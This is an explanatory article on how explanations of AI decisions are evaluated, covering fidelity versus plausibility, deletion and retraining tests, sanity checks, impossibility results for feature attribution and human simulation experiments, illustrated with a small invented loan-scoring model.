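# How to judge whether explanations of AI decisions help people

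## What can it mean for an explanation of an AI decision to be good?

Explainable AI (XAI) is the branch of machine learning that tries to show people why a model produced a particular output. Most current models are neural networks, which compute their outputs using millions or billions of learned numbers, and nobody can tell by reading those numbers why one applicant got a loan and another did not. An explanation is anything given to a person to help them understand why, such as a heatmap laid over an image, a list of reasons, or a contrasting case that would have produced a different output. Many explanations are post-hoc, meaning that a separate method produces them after training, for a model that wasn't designed to be readable.

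Some AI systems don't need to explain their decisions. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) give the example of software that sorts letters by postal code. They argue that explanation is unnecessary where mistakes have no serious consequences or long experience has shown that the system works, and that the need for it arises when people cannot write down their goals in full. A lender, for example, may want fair decisions without being able to list every kind of unfairness beforehand, so somebody has to look at the reasons for a decision and judge whether it is fair. That only works if the explanation is good, and "good" has at least four meanings. Even in a tiny example, an explanation can be good in one sense but not another.

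### A loan model with three inputs

Suppose a lender scores applicants on income, debt and postcode, with this invented formula:

score = income − 2 × debt − 20 (if the postcode is on a certain list)

Income and debt are in thousands of dollars, and the lender approves anyone who scores 20 or more. Real credit models are far more complicated, but with this simple one, anyone can check an explanation against the actual rule.

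One applicant earns $46,000, owes $11,000 and lives in a listed postcode. The score is 46 − 22 − 20 = 4, and the lender refuses. An attribution is an explanation that gives each input a number for its contribution to the output. Contributions need a point of comparison, so take an approved applicant who earns $50,000, owes $10,000 and lives elsewhere, with a score of 30. The attribution divides the 26-point gap between them:

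| Input | Refused applicant | Approved applicant | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | $46,000 | $50,000 | −4 |
| Debt | $11,000 | $10,000 | −2 |
| Postcode | listed | not listed | −20 |
| Score | 4 | 30 | −26 |

The numbers depend on whom the applicant is compared with. Against someone who only just passed, with an income of $42,000, a debt of $11,000 and an unlisted postcode, the same applicant's income would count +4, debt 0 and postcode −20. Both attributions are accurate answers to different questions. For letters that tell people why a lender turned them down, *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) favours a comparison close to the approval line, because it shows applicants where they fell short of the standard they had to meet.

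### Fidelity, plausibility, understanding, usefulness

Fidelity, which many papers call faithfulness, is how accurately an explanation reflects what drives the model's output. The table above has perfect fidelity for the single-input changes it shows, because replacing any one input with the approved applicant's value raises the score by exactly the amount listed. A neural network has no short formula to check an explanation against, so researchers have to estimate fidelity indirectly, usually by altering inputs and observing how the output changes.

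Plausibility is how convincing or sensible an explanation seems to people, whether or not it is true of the model. Suppose the lender writes to the applicant that it refused the loan because they had too much debt for their income. Almost anyone would accept that, because lenders do care about debt, but it is false about this model. Debt accounts for only 2 of the 26 points, and an applicant who brought both debt and income to the approved applicant's level would score 10 and be refused again. The letter also leaves out the postcode, which in many cities tracks ethnicity.

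US lending law addresses this danger. Lenders must give refused applicants the principal reasons, partly to discourage discrimination. Shanklin and colleagues point out that a lender free to give unfaithful reasons could offer an innocuous one when the real reason was a protected characteristic. The official interpretation of the rules therefore requires reasons that "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which oversees the rules, withdrew its guidance on complex algorithms in 2025, but the requirement still stands.

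Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argued that researchers routinely confuse fidelity with plausibility, and that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg also argued that people cannot judge fidelity by looking at an explanation, because anyone who knew the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2026) explains why looking is not enough. When a heatmap highlights something odd, the model may be relying on the wrong thing, or the explanation method may have failed. A sensible heatmap can also mislead, since a method can highlight the bird in a photograph when the classifier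 depends on the background. An applicant who finds it absurd to lose 20 points for a postcode has the same problem, because the fault is in the model but the applicant cannot tell that from the table.

Understanding is what a person can show they know about a model, and experimenters usually measure it by asking the person to predict the model's outputs. A reader of the table can work out that the same applicant in an unlisted postcode would score 24 and pass. If the applicant instead owed only $3,000, the score would be exactly 20, also a pass, but a reader could easily guess wrong because debt has the smallest number in the table. That number is small only because this applicant's debt differs little from the approved applicant's, so an attribution with no errors can still give someone a mistaken idea of the model.

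Usefulness is how much an explanation improves a person's performance on a stated task. If the task is to get the loan next year, paying off $8,000 or earning $16,000 more would be enough. The table shows neither change and most strongly suggests moving house. *Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026), an ICML machine-learning conference paper, gives a more extreme example of an explanation that is faithful but useless to the applicant. It is a contrasting case that correctly tells the applicant that someone of a different age or race would have been approved. No applicant can act on that, but it would be very useful to someone investigating discrimination.

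The mismatch also occurs in procedures that banks might use. Shanklin and colleagues examined one that researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo proposed for choosing which reasons to print. It relies on Shapley values, which average each factor's effect over every order in which the factors could change. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of available credit add 4 to an applicant's risk score, but only when they occur together, while late payments add 3 and recent credit enquiries add 2.5 independently. The method splits the joint effect into 2 and 2. A notice with room for two reasons therefore lists late payments and enquiries, although correcting either factor in the pair would remove 4 points, more than correcting either listed reason. If the entry for credit use were a mistake, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it. Ranking factors by what each would change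 alone doesn't always work either. If either of two faults is enough to trigger the same penalty, fixing one leaves the penalty in place, so that ranking would attribute none of the penalty to either fault.

An explanation can be useful without being faithful to how the model works, so an improvement in users' decisions doesn't prove that the explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagined a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust the model's answer when punctuation was highlighted, and they would make better decisions, but they would learn nothing from the highlights about how the model works.

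A user's satisfaction with an explanation does not prove that it is useful. In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) had online workers practise chess puzzles with a program that recommended moves. One group got placebo explanations, such as "This move is the most advantageous", which added nothing to the recommendation. Another got informative ones, such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn", and a third got none. Satisfaction did not differ significantly between the groups. On later puzzles without help, however, the informative group scored significantly higher than the placebo group, averaging 0.129 against 0.102 on a measure that rewarded speed and few mistakes. The group without explanations averaged 0.110, which was not significantly different from either. The satisfaction survey had only 29 to 35 respondents per group, so it could have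 missed a moderate difference. The researchers also wrote the explanations by hand, to teach chess rather than to show how a model works.

### Who needs the explanation, and for what

Whether an explanation is useful depends on the task, and the people around a loan model have different tasks. A developer wants to find faults, such as a postcode list that came from a bad data file. An auditor or regulator wants to understand the pattern over thousands of decisions and may be willing to spend days on it. The loan officer has a few minutes to decide whether to follow or overrule the model on one application. The applicant wants to know what to change, or whether there are grounds for a complaint, and probably knows nothing about machine learning. Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed these differences (one decision or the general pattern, time available, expertise) as the likely reasons why an explanation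 that works in one setting fails in another.

European law approaches explanations from the applicant's side. A mobile operator in Austria refused a customer a contract after an automated credit check. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, says the customer has a right to an explanation that lets them understand and challenge the decision. The court added that providing a complex formula would not be enough. No explanation is more faithful than the formula itself, so the court was asking for something besides fidelity.

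### Three levels of testing

Doshi-Velez and Kim grouped the ways of testing explanations by how close they come to real use, and most later work has kept their groups.

Application-grounded tests have real users do the real task, or a shortened version of it. For the loan model, officers might decide actual applications with and without explanations while researchers count the errors. The paper's examples include doctors making diagnoses and a homework-hint system that researchers judge by students' later test results. The paper also sets a demanding baseline, which is how much an explanation written by another person would have helped. These tests give the strongest evidence but cost the most, because experts' time is expensive.

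In human-grounded tests, laypeople do a proxy task, which is a simplified version of the work the explanation is meant to support. They may choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output from an input and an explanation, or say what would have to change for the output to change. Choosing the better explanation tests plausibility, whereas predicting the output tests understanding.

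In functionally-grounded tests, a program calculates some property of the explanation, such as its brevity or fidelity, and no people take part. Dembinsky and colleagues found 362 publications on such measures and sorted them into 41 groups. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought these tests most appropriate once experiments with people had shown that the property matters, and perhaps also for immature methods or where experiments on people would be unethical. They did not determine which calculated properties predict success in which applications.

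### What researchers test in practice

Researchers now test explanations by calculation more often than with users. Moshkovitz and colleagues analysed 617 papers on explainability from 2023 and 2024 at three leading machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. About 77% proposed a new method as their main contribution. While 56% reported testing fidelity, only 11% included user studies.

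A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read each paper and answered twenty yes-or-no questions about what it claimed. The researchers checked 25 of the answers by hand and agreed with 88%, but with so small a sample the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 96%. The survey's figures are therefore approximate, although the share of papers with user studies varied only from 9% to 11% across the surveyed conferences. A smaller check of two conferences on computer vision and language processing found a share closer to 20%. The survey did not cover conferences on human-computer interaction, where user studies are more common. Some of the 617 papers study the insides of neural networks as a scientific question, with no user in mind, so the absence of a user study is not always a fault.

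The same team surveyed 34 people who had used explanation methods in a recent project. To check that the explanations were correct, 15 said they had compared them with expert knowledge, 12 had used a quantitative measure and 4 had run a user study. Five had not checked but assumed the explanations were correct because they matched expectations, and another 3 had not checked and were unsure. The most common check, comparison with expert knowledge, tests plausibility rather than correctness. Fifteen respondents said they did not know how to check quality, yet 26 said the methods had helped them moderately or significantly. The sample is small and self-selected, and 24 of the 34 worked in academia, so the survey is weak evidence about industry.

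Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) report a much lower figure for human testing in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*. They searched the Scopus database and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI, of which 253 had terms in the title or abstract that suggested testing with people. They read those 253 and counted 128 that had tested explanations on people, or 0.7% of all the papers found. Suh told MIT Lincoln Laboratory, where the team works, that they had expected 30% or 40%.

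The 0.7% is better read as a minimum. The team never opened the other 18,001 papers, and their search required a word like "human" or "user" just before a word from a short list that included "evaluation", "feedback" and "interview". The list did not include "study", so an abstract that mentioned only a "user study" would not have matched. The search also left out workshop papers and anything not in English. Suh and colleagues reply that even a tenfold error would bring the share to only 7%. But they also cite an earlier review by Nauta and colleagues, in which one in five of 300 papers from leading AI conferences had tested with users. For conference papers, a share between a tenth and a fifth is more believable.

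Their close reading of the 128 papers is more reliable than the headline number. Thirteen papers did not report how many people took part. Many relied on college students, even where the intended users were doctors or pilots, and some had only two or three experts. Many simply asked participants whether they found the method explainable, or which of two explanations was more explainable when the alternative was obviously bad.

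## What do fidelity scores measure, and where do they fail?

To estimate the fidelity of an explanation of a neural network, researchers first work out what should happen after a certain change if the explanation is right. They then make the change, such as removing inputs, retraining the model or scrambling its learned numbers, and compare the result with their prediction. The best-known tests apply to attributions, and some of the tests' problems come from how attribution methods calculate their scores.

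### How attribution methods get their numbers

The simplest attributions are gradients. A gradient is the rate at which the output changes when one input changes slightly and the others stay the same. In the loan model it is 1 for income and −2 for debt, whatever the applicant earns or owes. An image classifier has a gradient for every pixel, and the map of these gradients tends to be noisy, so SmoothGrad averages the maps from many copies of the image, each with random noise added. Integrated Gradients moves in a straight line from a baseline, such as a black image, to the real image. It averages each pixel's gradient along the way and multiplies the result by the pixel's total change.

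Other methods remove part of the input and record how the output changes. Occlusion covers one patch of an image at a time. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) covers random combinations of patches instead. A pixel's importance is then the model's average output over the masked images in which that pixel stays visible.

The Wells Fargo procedure relied on Shapley values, which are averages over every possible order of the inputs. SHAP is a widely used method for estimating them. Anyone using it has to decide what the model receives in place of a missing input. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) explains that the replacement can come from the whole data set or only from cases that match the known inputs. If the missing input is the income of an applicant with heavy debts, that means trying either every income in the data or only the incomes of people with similar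 debts. Unless the inputs are independent, the two choices give different Shapley values.

Local surrogate methods approximate the model near one input with a much simpler model. LIME, the best known, makes many random variations of the input, runs the model on each, and fits a weighted sum to the results. The weights in that sum are the attribution. If the real model behaves in a complicated way near the input, a weighted sum may approximate it poorly.

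### Deletion and insertion

Petsiuk and colleagues also proposed two scores, deletion and insertion, that don't depend on human judgement. Researchers had often evaluated heatmaps by comparing them with boxes people drew around objects. But if a classifier recognises cars partly by the road beneath them, an accurate heatmap scores badly because the road lies outside the box.

To calculate a deletion score, a program removes parts of the input one by one, starting with the part the explanation ranks highest, and records the model's output each time. If the top-ranked parts are the ones the model relies on, the output should fall quickly. The score is the area under the curve of these outputs, so lower is better.

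A hypothetical model reads the review "Slow but utterly charming" and gives a probability of 0.90 that it is positive. Explanation A ranks the words in the order charming, utterly, but, slow. Explanation B swaps the top two.

| Words removed | Text left under A | Output | Text left under B | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Slow but utterly charming | 0.90 | Slow but utterly charming | 0.90 |
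| 1 | Slow but utterly | 0.20 | Slow but charming | 0.85 |
| 2 | Slow but | 0.15 | Slow but | 0.15 |
| 3 | Slow | 0.10 | Slow | 0.10 |
| 4 | (nothing) | 0.50 | (nothing) | 0.50 |

Averaging each pair of neighbouring outputs, then averaging the four results, gives the area. For A, the four results are 0.55, 0.175, 0.125 and 0.30, so the score is about 0.29. For B, they are 0.875, 0.50, 0.125 and 0.30, so the score is 0.45. A's lower score is better, which is the correct result because removing "charming" alone lowers the output by 0.70, while removing "utterly" alone lowers it by only 0.05.

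Insertion works in the opposite direction. The program starts from an empty or blurred input, adds the highest-ranked parts first and measures how quickly the output rises, so a higher score is better.

Even in this small case, the model receives text that nobody would write, "Slow but utterly", and its output may reflect the odd wording as much as the missing word. The same problem occurs with images. Petsiuk and colleagues warned that revealing an oval region on a plain background may lead the classifier to report a balloon, so they began insertion from a blurred image. For deletion they used a constant colour, because a good classifier can often infer what small blurred patches contain from their surroundings.

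The result also depends on how the program removes a word. If it leaves a blank instead of closing the gap, removing "charming" lowers the output only to 0.70, because the model predicts praise after "slow but utterly". Removing "utterly" lowers the output to 0.50, because the blank could stand for "hardly". If the later outputs are 0.50, 0.30 and 0.50 for both explanations, A scores 0.55 and B scores 0.50. B now wins, although neither the model nor the explanations have changed.

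Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, found this instability in real image classifiers. They compared more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 images, replacing the removed pixels with zeros, average values, noise or shuffled patches, among other options. The deletion score ranked the methods differently depending on the replacement.

They also proved that this happens with a model that is just a weighted sum. If the program replaces inputs with zero, Integrated Gradients, occlusion and RISE get the best possible deletion score. If it adds random noise instead, plain gradients and SmoothGrad get the best possible score. The loan model shows why. Setting the refused applicant's income to zero moves the score by 46 and setting the debt to zero moves it by 22, so income seems more important. But raising income by $1,000 moves the score by 1 and raising debt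 by the same amount moves it by 2, so debt seems more important.

Insertion rankings were steadier, but this was because about 80% of the insertion score came from images so altered that they no longer resembled the classifier's training data. Most of the deletion score came from images that still did. Realistic replacements create a different problem, because they can put the removed evidence back. If a classifier identifies huskies by the snow behind them, an image generator that fills in the removed snow will add more snow. Picard and colleagues instead computed a replacement image for each model, designed to leave the model's final layer with no information. This removed more information with less distortion than the usual replacements, but did not eliminate the trade-off between the two.

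According to *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022), sharply focused heatmaps score better on deletion, while spread-out heatmaps score better on insertion. A good score on only one of these measures may therefore partly reflect how focused the heatmap is.

### Retraining after removal

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, tried to separate the effect of losing information from the effect of altered images being unfamiliar to the model. In their test, called remove-and-retrain (ROAR), they used an attribution method to rank the pixels of every training and test image, and replaced a fixed share of the top-ranked pixels, from 10% to 90%, with the average colour. Then they trained new models from scratch on the altered images. Because the new models were trained on such images, any loss of accuracy should come mainly from lost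 information.

When Hooker and colleagues removed 90% of the pixels at random, the original classifier's accuracy fell from about 77% to 0.5%, but classifiers retrained on the altered images still reached about 64%. Most of the original drop therefore came from the images being unfamiliar to the classifier. The team got a similar result with artificial data in which only 4 of 16 inputs carried information. Without retraining, accuracy dropped quickly even when they removed the 12 useless inputs first, so the worst possible ranking looked informative. With retraining, accuracy held until the team began removing the useful inputs.

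On this test, plain gradients and Integrated Gradients were no better than choosing pixels at random. Guided backpropagation, a gradient method that discards negative signals as it works back through the network, was no better either. Only SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, two methods that combine many noisy maps, clearly beat random choice.

The drawback is that the explanation describes the original model, not the retrained one, which may learn to use information that the original ignored. Hooker and colleagues acknowledged that the models differ, and that if two regions carry the same information, removing one may not lower a retrained model's accuracy.

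An explanation can also score better on ROAR without containing more information about the model. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, blurred finished attribution maps without running the model again, so the blurring could not add information about it. Blurring still improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons, though some improvements were small. It improved the result on a variant called ROAD in 78 of 81.

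This is probably because blurred maps remove solid blocks of the image. When Song and colleagues removed half of the pixels from bird photographs at random, retrained models reached 71% accuracy. When they removed a single random rectangle of the same area, accuracy was 28%. Neither mask depended on the model. They also constructed a case with two inputs, only one of which predicts the label. An explanation that always highlights the predictive input gets the best ROAR score, whichever input the model uses.

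*Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, AAAI conference, 2026) identifies another fault in ROAR, which removes the inputs with the highest attributions but leaves those with large negative ones. Suppose part of a photograph of a kite raises the model's raw score for "kite" a little and its raw score for "parachute" a lot. Because the model's probabilities must add up to 1, that part can lower the probability of "kite" and so get a negative attribution. ROAR then leaves it in the image, and the retrained model can learn to recognise kites from it. As a result, accuracy barely falls and a good explanation looks bad.

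Cai and colleagues propose keeping the highest-ranked inputs, removing the rest and retraining, so that higher accuracy means a better explanation. In the version that needs the least computation, they retrain only the original model's final classification layer, using a tenth of the training data. This was about 100 times faster than full retraining, and it keeps the retrained model closer to the one that the explanation describes.

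On three small image data sets, ROAR again ranked plain gradients, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients below random choice, while the new tests consistently ranked Integrated Gradients first. On the much larger ImageNet, the researchers measured the gap between accuracy after keeping the top-ranked pixels and accuracy after removing the pixels with the largest attributions of either sign. Integrated Gradients had a gap of 21.5 on the ResNet50 network but only 3.3 on SwinT, where it was barely distinguishable from random choice. A version that added noise along the path had a gap of about 30 on both networks.

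The paper corrects a fault in ROAR, but its case for the new tests is partly circular. Cai and colleagues had theoretical grounds for expecting Integrated Gradients to score best, and they treated that result as evidence that the tests work. They also replaced removed pixels with the same baseline Integrated Gradients uses, which may have favoured it. The failure on SwinT is more informative because it contradicted their expectation. Keeping the top-ranked inputs tests only whether those inputs are enough to classify the image, so an explanation could pass while missing other inputs the model used.

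### Tests with a known answer

Researchers can avoid some of these difficulties by building a task where they already know the right explanation. DFKI, the German research centre where Dembinsky and colleagues work, lists several methods in its online catalogue of tests. Researchers can generate pictures of simple shapes and let one shape determine the label, arrange photographs in a grid so that only one square contains the relevant object, or plant a trigger, such as a small patch that changes the model's answer. Then they check whether the highest attribution falls inside the relevant region, or how much of the total attribution does.

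These tests assume that an accurate model uses the intended inputs. If every picture with a red square also has a darker background, a classifier can get every answer right from the background, and a heatmap that faithfully shows this will fail the test. DFKI acknowledges that data sets built to allow only one valid explanation sometimes allow more. A trigger is safer, because researchers can remove it and confirm that the answer changes.

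When people mark the relevant region by hand, the same calculation measures plausibility, because the marks show what people consider relevant. *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (Akter et al., 2026) makes this point about tumour scans. High accuracy on the paper's data does not prove that a classifier relies mainly on the tumour, since the choice of scan slice and the anatomy may also help it. Greater overlap between heatmaps and the marked tumour therefore does not by itself show that the classifier relies more on the tumour.

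### Randomising the model

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed a more modest test. If a heatmap shows what a network has learned, it should change when that learning is removed. They replaced a trained network's learned numbers with random ones, starting with the layers nearest the output and working back, and compared the heatmap at each stage with the original. They also trained networks on shuffled labels, so that a picture of a shoe might be labelled "shirt", until the networks had memorised more than 95% of the labels. They compared these networks' heatmaps with those from networks trained on the true labels.

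Heatmaps from plain gradients changed substantially when the network was randomized, as did those from Grad-CAM, which builds a coarse heatmap from the network's last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation's heatmaps hardly changed, even when the whole network was random. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that outlines shapes without a trained model. With Integrated Gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible when the network was largely random, because the method multiplies gradients by the image itself, but the pattern of positive and negative values no longer matched the original.

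Passing the check proves little, because a meaningless pattern would also pass if it changed with the network's weights. Failing is stronger evidence against a method, but it isn't always conclusive. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that the outcome depends on the task and the images. In its experiments, some pictures contained two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed these modified checks, producing maps that highlighted the object that determined the label and differed visibly from those of a random network.

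### Which score to believe

Different fidelity scores often rank attribution methods differently. *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (2024) found that scores based on gradual pixel removal and scores that correlate attributions with model outputs tend to produce similar rankings, while scores designed to correct their faults produced quite different ones. Agreement between two similarly built scores therefore only weakly confirms a ranking. Shanklin and colleagues point out that a developer's or auditor's choice of fidelity definition partly determines which of two explanations counts as more faithful. A high score may not even rule out an absurd explanation. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) describes Fake-CAM, a deliberately wrong heatmap that beat leading methods on existing scores.

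### What an accurate attribution can leave unknown

Even an attribution that is exactly right by its own definition may not tell a person what the model would do if an input changed. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved this for attributions that are complete and linear, which include SHAP and Integrated Gradients. An attribution is complete if its numbers add up to the difference between the model's output for this input and its average output over the baseline:

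sum of contributions = f(x) − average of f over the baseline

The loan table was complete in this sense because its contributions added up to the 26-point gap. An attribution is linear if it treats separate effects separately, so when a model is a sum of functions that each use one input, each input must get the number it would get if its function were the whole model.

Suppose a model uses only income and gives a score of 10 to an applicant earning $46,000 and 30 at the baseline of $80,000. Completeness requires income's attribution to be −20. It is −20 whether the score rises steadily between those incomes, so that an extra $1,000 helps the applicant, or dips just above $46,000 before climbing, so that an extra $1,000 hurts.

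The theorem extends this to models with many inputs, under two assumptions:

- The input in question can vary continuously around its present value, and the baseline includes values outside the range of changes that the person is asking about.
- The set of possible models is rich enough to include models that behave in either of the ways under test within that range and follow simple straight-line pieces outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size generally satisfy this.

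A person now has to decide between two hypotheses about the model, such as "the score rises with income here" and "the score falls with income here", using only the attribution. Specificity is the lowest probability of a correct decision over all models for which "rises" is true, and sensitivity is the same for "falls". The theorem states:

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

Someone who ignores the attribution and flips a coin gets 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so using the attribution isn't guaranteed to beat guessing. Bilodeau and colleagues prove this by constructing two models that behave differently near the input, then adjusting the models' behavior farther from the input until both get the same attribution.

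An attribution score of 0 can mislead in the same way. Cai and colleagues describe a model that computes (a − b)², with a baseline where both inputs are 0 and a case where both are 1. The output stays at 0 along the straight line between them, so Integrated Gradients assigns 0 to each input. Yet changing either input alone to 0 would raise the output to 1. They suggest that such cancellation may help explain the failure on SwinT.

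The theorem describes the worst case over all possible models, and training might produce easier ones, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained networks on five tabular and three image data sets. They tested whether attributions showed if the model was sensitive to an input and which way to change it. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was near chance on images. The image tests concerned single pixels, though, while people usually look at heatmaps to learn about whole regions.

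The theorem does not apply to linear models, whose behaviour these attributions reveal correctly. It also doesn't rule out plain gradients, which are reliable for small enough changes. Someone who knows something else about the model, such as that its score never falls as income rises, may do better than guessing. Anyone who can run the model can also test changes directly. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that with ten inputs and a model whose output cannot change too abruptly, about 20,000 runs would detect sensitivity to a small change more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms.

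*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves another limit when inputs are correlated. If income and rent carry much the same information, two equally accurate models may rely on different ones. No ranking of the inputs can then be faithful to each model, stay the same for both, and order every pair of inputs.

### The case for fidelity, and the limits of human approval

Fidelity is hard to measure, but some purposes require it. A developer looking for a fault needs to know what drives the model, and US lenders must give refused applicants the real reasons. Automatic scores can also favour an explanation that people find odd, such as one that highlights the road under a car. The randomisation check showed that some popular methods produced convincing heatmaps that depended little on what the network had learned. People could not have discovered this by judging how sensible the heatmaps looked.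 However, a more faithful explanation may not be more helpful to its reader.

Jacovi and Goldberg object that people do not know the model well enough to judge fidelity. This rules out using satisfaction ratings to measure fidelity, and also scoring explanations against reasons that human annotators have marked. Annotators mark what a model ought to use, and a faithful explanation of a mistake may need to show something else. Researchers also cannot infer fidelity from better decisions, as the example of highlighted punctuation showed. If researchers have planted a trigger, they know part of what the model did, so they can compare the explanation with the trigger and don't need people to rate it.

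The argument doesn't apply to tests of usefulness. If the claim is that doctors make fewer mistakes with an explanation, researchers can count the mistakes. Jacovi and Goldberg accept that such tests are important for some uses. They also describe forward simulation as a way to measure how well an explanation matches the model. A person predicts the model's output from the input and the explanation, and researchers compare the prediction with the actual output, although the result also depends on the person's skill and prior knowledge.

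Jacovi and Goldberg also object to treating fidelity as all or nothing. Every explanation simplifies the model, so a critic can always find an input for which it is wrong. They want researchers to establish when a method is faithful enough to be useful for a particular model, task or range of inputs. To decide what is faithful enough, researchers would need to know how people use the explanation and how much harm a given error causes.

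## How do experiments test whether a person understands a model?

Doshi-Velez and Kim described two ways to test whether people can predict a model's behavior. In forward simulation, people predict the model's output for a given input. In counterfactual simulation, they see an input and the model's output, then consider a changed version of the input. In Doshi-Velez and Kim's version, people look for a change that would alter the output. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, made the changes for them and asked what the model would do. This form is easier to run with many participants and is now the usual one.

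### How a simulation experiment runs

A forward simulation of the loan model could begin with a training phase of 20 applications. Participants guess whether the model approved each one and then learn what it did. A random half of the participants also see an attribution with each decision. The other half, the comparison group, see only the applications and decisions. In the test phase, everyone predicts the model's decisions on 20 new applications without feedback, so they can't keep learning. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used this schedule of 20 trials with feedback and 20 without in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* to compare explanations of different accuracy, after checking that participants had understood the instructions.

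Experimenters also have to decide whether to show explanations with the test items. Baer and colleagues did, as highlighted stretches of a chart, so their test measured what people could work out with an explanation in front of them. A test without explanations measures what people remember from training.

The usual measure of success is the gain:

gain = accuracy with explanations − accuracy without explanations

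Suppose the comparison group gets 12 of 20 predictions right on average, or 60%, and the group with attributions gets 15 of 20, or 75%. The gain is 15 percentage points. With only two possible answers, a person who guessed would get about 10 of 20 right, so the comparison group learned a little by watching the model without attributions. A researcher who reported only the 75% would credit the attributions with that learning too.

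The size of the gain also depends on how hard the model is to predict. If the comparison group already gets 19 of 20 predictions right, no explanation can add more than 5 percentage points. So a gain of 5 points on one task and 15 on another doesn't prove that the second explanation was better.

A counterfactual test could use the refused loan applicant. Participants learn that the model refused the loan, and half of them also see the attribution. Then they all predict whether the model would have approved the loan if the debt had been $3,000. It would have, but participants who saw the attribution might wrongly predict a refusal because the attribution gives debt a small number.

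A forward test can demand more memory than a counterfactual test. Hase and Bansal did not let participants look back at the training examples during their forward test, and some said they had trouble remembering what they had learned. A counterfactual test shows participants everything they need on the screen, but it covers only cases similar to those they have already seen explained.

### Predicting the model, not the truth

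Participants must predict what the model will do, even when they think it will be wrong. One of Hase and Bansal's models labelled sentences from film reviews as positive or negative and was right 81% of the time. A careful reader who had never seen the model could predict about 81% of its outputs by judging the sentences correctly. To tell whether someone understands the model, an experimenter needs cases where the model makes mistakes.

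Hase and Bansal therefore chose test items so that the model was right on half and wrong on half. Someone who always gave the true label would score 50%, the same as guessing. In the counterfactual test, the change to the input had an even chance of altering the model's output, so always answering "no change" was also no better than guessing.

A score on balanced items is a fair measure of what people know about the model, but it doesn't show how often they would predict it correctly in ordinary use, where mistakes are less common. Baer and colleagues instead used artificial charts that a simulated AI sorted into "Class A" and "Class B". Participants couldn't have an opinion about the right answer beforehand, but the task doesn't resemble one that people do at work.

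### Explanations that give away the answer

In the forward test that Doshi-Velez and Kim originally proposed, the person sees an explanation of the same output they have to predict. Hase and Bansal pointed out that many explanations make this prediction trivial. LIME's display, for example, includes an estimate of the model's predicted probability. The loan table has the same problem. Its bottom row shows a score of 4, so anyone who knows that the pass mark is 20 can predict a refusal without looking at the contributions. Hase and Bansal found three earlier studies that used the same items for explaining and testing.

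Explanations in words give away answers more subtly, because a reason usually points to its conclusion. In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) give the example of a multiple-choice question about what might happen to marathon runners who push themselves too hard. The options were passing out, death and exhaustion, and a model's explanation was that people who run too hard are "likely to be exhausted". An observer could pick the model's answer from those words without reading the question.

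Hase and colleagues call this leakage. They estimated that it occurred in about 85% of the explanations people had written for a set of common-sense questions, and in about 97% of those written for a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. They don't consider leakage a fault in itself, since a good reason for an answer will often reveal the answer. But they wanted to know whether an explanation also helps an observer in some other way, so they proposed a score that adjusts for leakage.

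An observer predicts the model's output for each item under three conditions: from the input alone, from the explanation alone, and from both together. If the observer is right from the explanation alone, the item counts as leaking. For each item, let

- a = 1 if the observer is right from the input and explanation together, and 0 otherwise
- b = 1 if the observer is right from the input alone, and 0 otherwise

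The leakage-adjusted simulatability score, or LAS, is then

LAS₁ = average of (a − b) over the leaking items

LAS₀ = average of (a − b) over the other items

LAS = (LAS₀ + LAS₁) / 2

In an invented set of 100 items, 80 of them leaking, the results might be:

| Items | Number | Right from input alone | Right with explanation too | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking | 80 | 60 | 80 | +25 points |
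| Not leaking | 20 | 12 | 11 | −5 points |
| All | 100 | 72 | 91 | +19 points |

The plain gain is 19 points, but the LAS is (25 − 5) / 2 = 10 points. It is lower because the explanations slightly misled the observer on the 20 items where they didn't reveal the answer, and the LAS gives those items as much weight as the other 80.

This adjustment changed the ranking of some real explanations. Hase and colleagues trained a language model to answer the common-sense questions and then explain its answers. The observer predicted 92% of the model's answers when it had the model's explanations, and 90% of people's answers when it had people's explanations. But the LAS was −1.3 for the model's explanations and 14.7 for people's, each with a margin of error of about 4 points.

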